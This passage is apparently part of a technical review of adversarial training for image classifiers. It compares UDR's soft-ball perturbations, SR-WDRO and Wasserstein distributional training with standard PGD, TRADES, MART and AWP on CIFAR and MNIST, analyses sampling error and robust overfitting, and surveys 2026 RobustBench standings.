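| CIFAR-10 | PGD training | 86.4% → 86.4% | 46.0% → 48.9% | 42.5% → 44.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 80.8% → 84.4% | 51.9% → 53.6% | 49.1% → 49.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | MART | 81.9% → 80.1% | 53.3% → 54.1% | 48.2% → 49.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD training | 72.4% → 73.5% | 41.7% → 45.1% | 39.3% → 41.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 68.1% → 69.6% | 49.7% → 49.9% | 46.7% → 47.8% |
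| CIFAR-100 | MART | 68.1% → 67.5% | 49.8% → 52.0% | 44.8% → 48.5% |
| MNIST | PGD training | 99.4% → 99.5% | 94.0% → 94.3% | 88.9% → 90.0% |
| MNIST | TRADES | 99.4% → 99.4% | 95.1% → 96.9% | 90.9% → 92.2% |
| MNIST | MART | 99.3% → 99.3% | 94.7% → 96.0% | 90.6% → 92.3% |

Bui and colleagues write that on the two CIFAR datasets, UDR-PGD improves on PGD training by over 3 points against every attack, but the gains they report against AutoAttack are 2.3 and 2.6 points.

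The CIFAR-100 radius of 0.01 is about a third of the usual 8/255. When models were trained and tested at 8/255, accuracy under PGD rose from 22.8% to 26.5% for PGD training, but only from 30.3% to 30.8% for TRADES and from 32.0% to 32.3% for MART. The large MART gain in the table therefore did not appear at the standard radius.

They also attacked each model with adversarial examples made for other models. The UDR-PGD model classified about 64% of these correctly, and the PGD-trained model about 62%. This attack doesn't use the tested model's gradients, so UDR-PGD's gain probably doesn't come only from gradients that mislead the PGD attack. But transferred examples are a weak test, since both models did far worse against examples made specifically for them.

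### How much could be sampling error?

With 1,000 test images, an accuracy of 42.5% has a standard error of √(0.425 × 0.575/1000), or about 1.6 points. If AutoAttack had used different images for the two models, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be 2.2 points, almost as large as the 2.3-point gain on CIFAR-10.

Testing both models on the same images, as Bui and colleagues probably did, reduces the error. Only images on which exactly one of the two models is robust then affect the difference. If these make up a share d of the n test images, the standard error is approximately

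$$\sqrt{d/n}$$

The standard error is 1.0 point if d is 10% and 1.4 points if it is 20%. The 2.3-point gain is more than two standard errors only if d is below about 13%, and the paper does not give d. The CIFAR-10 gains of 0.8 points for TRADES and 0.9 for MART would exceed two standard errors only if d were about 2% or less, which is implausible for separately trained networks, so neither gain is distinguishable from zero on its own.

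The results are more convincing taken together. The soft ball does better in all nine AutoAttack comparisons, which would happen about once in 500 tries if the methods were equally good and the comparisons independent. UDR-PGD also gains 2.9 points against the PGD attack on the full CIFAR-10 test set, about four standard errors even before accounting for the methods being tested on the same images.

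These calculations account only for variation from the choice of test images. Two runs of the same method can differ because of their random starting weights, and Bui and colleagues report a single figure for each method. They also chose the temperature by its results on CIFAR-10, but used the settings from the original papers for TRADES and MART.

### A larger network and the Carlini–Wagner attack

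The gains were smaller with WideResNet-34-10, a much larger network. This time AutoAttack covered all 10,000 test images. The comparison replaced MART with AWP (adversarial weight perturbation), which perturbs both the model's weights and its inputs during training. The last two columns show accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack at two values of its weight c.

| Loss | Natural accuracy | AutoAttack | c = 0.5 | c = 1 |
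|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 84.93% → 84.60% | 52.12% → 52.98% | 40.85% → 47.31% | 12.95% → 16.57% |
| TRADES | 85.70% → 84.93% | 53.82% → 54.45% | 47.65% → 49.14% | 21.03% → 23.28% |
| AWP | 85.57% → 85.51% | 53.91% → 54.40% | 49.91% → 54.44% | 18.97% → 23.61% |

Under AutoAttack, the gains are 0.5 to 0.9 points. The 0.86-point gain for PGD training is slightly more secure than the 2.3-point gain with ResNet-18 because it was measured on the full test set. It exceeds two standard errors as long as d, the share of test images that only one of the two models classifies correctly, is below about 18%. Bui and colleagues note that UDR-TRADES and UDR-AWP beat several methods then listed on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of AutoAttack results. They add in a footnote that AWP combined with TRADES scored higher there, at 56.17%.

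The gains against the Carlini–Wagner attack look much larger, averaging 5.25 points for PGD training over three values of c. But running the attack with a fixed c does not measure the distance to the nearest adversarial example, so Carlini and Wagner searched for a suitable c for each image.

A fixed c can make a model look more robust than it is. Suppose the correct class's raw score leads the runner-up's by 1, and the lead falls by 2 per unit of L2 distance, so the closest adversarial example is 0.5 away. The attack minimizes the squared distance plus c times the lead. With c = 0.7, it reaches the adversarial example. Halving all the model's raw scores changes none of its predictions and leaves the closest adversarial example 0.5 away, but the attack now stops at a distance of 0.35 and fails.

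A model can therefore do better under this attack just because its raw scores are smaller. Training on harder examples tends to make a model less confident, so it may well shrink these scores. Searching for the smallest perturbation of each image that fools the model would have avoided the problem.

### MNIST beyond the training radius

The paper's largest gains are on MNIST, when the PGD attack's radius exceeds the training radius of 0.3. Each cell again gives the accuracy with hard projection first, then with the soft ball.

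| Attack radius | PGD training | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 94.0% → 94.3% | 95.5% → 96.9% | 94.7% → 96.0% |
| 0.325 | 67.8% → 92.9% | 85.2% → 96.9% | 66.1% → 95.0% |
| 0.35 | 21.1% → 90.1% | 34.4% → 95.8% | 9.4% → 94.1% |
| 0.375 | 6.8% → 79.2% | 5.8% → 95.1% | 0.9% → 92.8% |
| 0.4 | 2.3% → 22.3% | 0.6% → 94.5% | 0.2% → 88.8% |
| 0.425 | 1.2% → 3.8% | 0.1% → 88.5% | 0.1% → 37.7% |

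The differences are too large to be explained by sampling error. Bui and colleagues attribute them to better generalization, but the UDR models probably saw larger perturbations in training. On MNIST, the search starts each pixel at a random offset between −0.3 and 0.3, then can move most pixels by 0.4, and the pull hardly restrains it. A pixel that the gradient always pushes the same way has an even chance of ending more than 0.4 from its clean value, while hard projection would have stopped it at 0.3. A fair comparison would include PGD training at a radius of 0.4, which the paper does not report.

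It is also unclear how robust these models are at the larger radii, because PGD was the only attack used there. At 0.3, UDR-TRADES had an accuracy of 96.9% under PGD but 92.2% under AutoAttack, so PGD was already missing some adversarial examples.

A network could be robust to perturbations of nearly 0.5 by treating every pixel value above 0.5 as white, since most MNIST pixels are close to black or white. This sharp threshold also makes the loss flat almost everywhere, which leaves a gradient attack without a useful gradient. High accuracy under PGD could therefore mean real robustness or a failed attack. Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that does not use gradients, would help distinguish the two.

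### Is the soft ball just a larger radius?

With the soft ball, UDR's perturbations on CIFAR-10 grew only slightly, with the largest change averaging 0.034 instead of 0.031. Bui and colleagues therefore trained ordinary PGD models at radii of 0.034 and 0.037 and attacked them with PGD. The table shows results for four of the six attack radii, and the last column averages the gain over all six.

| Training | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 20/255 | Average gain |
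|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 0.031 | 46.0% | 23.7% | 9.5% | 3.6% | |
| PGD, ε = 0.034 | 46.7% | 24.7% | 10.1% | 3.7% | 0.75 |
| PGD, ε = 0.037 | 44.9% | 23.7% | 10.0% | 3.8% | −0.07 |
| UDR-PGD, ε = 0.031 | 48.9% | 26.3% | 13.0% | 7.1% | 3.08 |

PGD training at a radius of 0.034 used perturbations of about the same size as UDR's at the end of training, but produced only a quarter of UDR's gain. This is the best evidence that the soft ball does more than enlarge the radius. UDR-PGD also had the same natural accuracy as ordinary PGD training at 0.031, whereas a larger radius usually lowers it.

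They also trained one model with a radius of 16/255 throughout and two whose radius changed between epochs 20 and 70, one rising from 8/255 to 16/255 and the other falling from 16/255 to 8/255. None of these beat UDR under PGD. But 16/255 is almost twice the size of UDR's perturbations, and the two changing radii stayed at their final values for the last 130 of 200 epochs. They didn't test fixed radii of 10/255 and 12/255, which are more plausible alternatives.

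Liu and colleagues did test those radii. PGD training at 10/255 was slightly more robust than UDR at 8/255 (43.17% versus 42.81% under AutoAttack), and PGD training at 12/255 was more robust still. This steady rise is hard to reconcile with the drop that Bui and colleagues found at 0.037 (about 9.4/255). The two studies used different learning rates and weight decay, and the earlier one also trained on clean images.

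Training with a larger radius lowers natural accuracy, so it is fairer to compare methods at the same natural accuracy. In the runs by Liu and colleagues, UDR trained at 8/255 had 83.87% natural accuracy. Interpolating between PGD training at 8/255 and 10/255 gives about 42.2% AutoAttack accuracy at that natural accuracy, 0.6 points below UDR. UDR's lead over PGD training at the same nominal radius was 1.2 points, so a larger effective radius could account for about half of it. The same calculation for UDR trained at 10/255 leaves a lead of 0.3 points, which is within the variation between runs.

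The gain also depended on the strength of the attack. Compared with PGD training at the same nominal radius, UDR's AutoAttack accuracy was 1.2 points higher at 8/255, 0.5 points higher at 6/255 and 0.3 points lower at 4/255. A slightly larger training radius would produce the same pattern, because it lowers accuracy somewhat against weak attacks and raises it against strong ones.

The source of any remaining advantage is unknown. Neither study reports a soft-ball run on images with the weight λ held fixed, so we can't tell whether learning it matters.

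### Robust overfitting

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) illustrates robust overfitting with a ResNet-18 trained on ten-step PGD examples. Robust test accuracy peaks right after the first learning rate cut, then falls significantly as training continues.

Liu and colleagues found that UDR has almost the same problem. They trained each model for 200 epochs and compared its best robust test accuracy with its final accuracy, both under a ten-step PGD attack at 8/255. The table also includes their own method, SR-WDRO (statistically robust Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization), which gives more weight to the altered images with the highest losses.

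| Network and dataset | Training | Natural | Best | Final | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | PGD | 84.80% | 52.91% | 45.16% | 7.75 |
| | UDR | 83.87% | 53.23% | 46.60% | 6.63 |
| | SR-WDRO | 83.34% | 51.95% | 48.58% | 3.36 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | PGD | 57.42% | 29.37% | 21.87% | 7.50 |
| | UDR | 56.20% | 29.35% | 22.07% | 7.28 |
| | SR-WDRO | 56.71% | 28.95% | 23.09% | 5.86 |
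| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | PGD | 86.51% | 55.64% | 48.81% | 6.83 |
| | UDR | 85.99% | 55.82% | 49.01% | 6.81 |
| | SR-WDRO | 84.52% | 53.87% | 51.26% | 2.61 |

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, UDR leads PGD training by 1.4 points at the end but by only 0.3 points at the best epoch. The other two comparisons show no clear advantage at either time. UDR-TRADES was also just 0.1 points better than TRADES, both at its best and at the end. Stopping PGD training at the right epoch would therefore improve robustness far more than switching to a soft ball. (The best epochs are slightly flattering because they were the best on the test data, but this applies to every method.)

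This may explain why the gains in the original paper vary. Bui and colleagues do not say which epoch their scores come from. Their ResNet-18 trained with PGD had 46.0% accuracy under PGD, close to the final figure here, and UDR's AutoAttack gain was 2.3 points. Their WideResNet trained with PGD had 55.04%, close to the best figure here, and the gain was 0.86 points. Part of the ResNet-18 gain could therefore come from slightly less overfitting, though the attacks and training settings were not identical.

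If the n images in a batch have losses L₁, …, Lₙ, SR-WDRO chooses weights p₁, …, pₙ that solve

$$\max_p \sum_{i=1}^n p_iL_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^n p_i=1,\qquad \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\frac{1/n}{p_i}\le\gamma$$

The last condition keeps the weights close to equal. For a batch of two images and the default γ of 0.1, the image with the higher loss gets a weight of 71% and the other gets 29%. Difficult images get more weight because the training set is only a sample, and such images may be more common in the full population.

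Compared with UDR, the new weights roughly halve the fall in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and raise the final model's accuracy under AutoAttack from 42.81% to 44.06%. But the best epoch is worse than UDR's in all three comparisons. On CIFAR-10, PGD training stopped at its best epoch also beats the best SR-WDRO model. SR-WDRO is therefore most useful when stopping early is impractical.

Most of the protection against overfitting probably comes from the weights rather than the soft ball. HR, an earlier method that also changes the weights but limits each perturbation separately, fell 3.90 points on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, close to SR-WDRO's 3.36. But on CIFAR-100, HR fell 7.20 points, hardly better than PGD training.

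Liu and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, the SR-WDRO training loss is an upper bound on the average adversarial loss on new data. The training radius must exceed the test radius by some margin σ. The bound is informative only if

$$\gamma>\frac{m\,\ln(4/\delta)}{n}$$

where n is now the number of training images, δ shrinks with σ, and m is the number of balls of radius δ needed to cover all possible images. They argue that this is practical because natural images vary in relatively few ways, about 26 dimensions for CIFAR-10.

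The condition still fails by a wide margin in their experiments. With σ = 2/255, δ is at most about 0.004, so two images in the same ball can differ by no more than about 2/255 in any pixel value. Almost no two CIFAR-10 photographs are that similar, so nearly every training image needs its own ball and m is at least about n. γ would then have to be at least about 7, roughly 70 times the default. The evidence for SR-WDRO therefore comes from its test results rather than the bound.

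The two soft-ball methods, UDR and SR-WDRO, train more slowly than PGD. An epoch took 63.1 seconds with PGD training, 70.5 with UDR (12% longer) and 71.1 with SR-WDRO (13% longer).

### Spreading the budget without a penalty

Projection can also let perturbations vary in size. In *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Bai, He and colleagues (2025) limit the root-mean-square L∞ distance over the whole dataset and enforce the limit by projection.

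Their method relies on a linear approximation of the loss. If image i has a gradient whose absolute values add up to gᵢ, moving it an L∞ distance rᵢ raises its loss by about gᵢrᵢ. For a root-mean-square budget of δ, the best distances are

$$r_i=\delta\,\frac{g_i}{\sqrt{\tfrac1n\sum_j g_j^2}}$$

Images with steeper losses therefore move further, as with WRM's quadratic penalty. Unlike WRM, the formula sets the average distance directly. With a budget of 0.5, images with gradient sizes of 0.5, 2 and 8 move about 0.05, 0.21 and 0.84.

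The denominator depends on every training image and changes whenever the model does. Recomputing it exactly would take too long, so Bai and colleagues estimate it from a random 10% of the training set before each update. They then give each batch its own budget and run a 20-step attack with projection within the batch. The attack's loss is flat for misclassified images, so it uses none of the budget on them. Bai and colleagues introduced this type of attack in 2023.

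*Distance Penalties in Place of Projection in Adversarial Training* fine-tunes five models from RobustBench for up to 20 epochs. The table gives accuracy before and after fine-tuning under two attacks, one with a limit of 8/255 on each image and one with a root-mean-square limit of 8/255.

| Original model | Extra training data | Natural | Limit per image | Average limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang et al. (TRADES) | none | 84.92% → 83.71% | 57.05% → 59.99% | 42.99% → 50.53% |
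| Chen and Lee | none | 86.54% → 85.44% | 60.14% → 62.12% | 43.76% → 53.42% |
| Gowal et al. | real images | 89.48% → 85.93% | 66.44% → 63.39% | 50.99% → 52.14% |
| Cui et al. | 20 million synthetic | 92.16% → 88.88% | 70.92% → 68.71% | 53.16% → 58.02% |
| Wang et al. | 20 million synthetic | 92.44% → 91.45% | 70.62% → 69.19% | 52.14% → 55.93% |

Fine-tuning made every model more robust to the attack with an average limit, the kind used during fine-tuning. Under the usual per-image limit, it helped the two models trained only on CIFAR-10 and hurt the other three. Bai and colleagues suggest that those three became less robust because fine-tuning used only the original CIFAR-10 images.

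The two gains under the per-image limit are harder to interpret. The experiments did not include fine-tuning the same models with ordinary TRADES as a control, so the extra epochs alone might have helped. The tests also used 20-step attacks rather than AutoAttack, so the scores cannot be compared with those on the leaderboard.

### The best results in 2026

UDR's scores were competitive in 2022, but the best models are now far more robust. As of 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench has 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 93.68% natural accuracy, compared with 54.45% and 84.93% for UDR-TRADES. Bartoldson and colleagues trained that model, a WideResNet-94-16, with an additional 300 million synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also lists it first.

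*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) instead names MeanSparse as the most robust model, with a score of 75.28%. MeanSparse modifies the Bartoldson model's activations after training. An attack adapted to that change lowered its score to 73.10%, which puts it second. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, invites such attacks from outside researchers to keep defences from becoming tailored to AutoAttack.

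The leading CIFAR-100 model, a WideResNet-70-16 trained with 50 million synthetic images, has a robust accuracy of 42.66%. Bunzel calculates that the 98 CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard have a mean robust accuracy of 53.44%, so UDR-TRADES would be about average.

Much of the gap comes from larger networks and extra data, which UDR did not use, and results without them are closer. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using a fast training method and choosing the epoch by robust accuracy on validation data. In its comparison, only a version of multi-step PGD training did better. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports 51.65% for its own method on CIFAR-10. UDR-TRADES reached 49.9% with a ResNet-18 in 2022, but on only 1,000 test images.

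None of the leading CIFAR-10 entries is listed as using a distance penalty. Their descriptions emphasize synthetic data and, for MeanSparse, changes made after training. A soft ball might still make such models slightly more robust, but the published UDR experiments did not use this much synthetic data.
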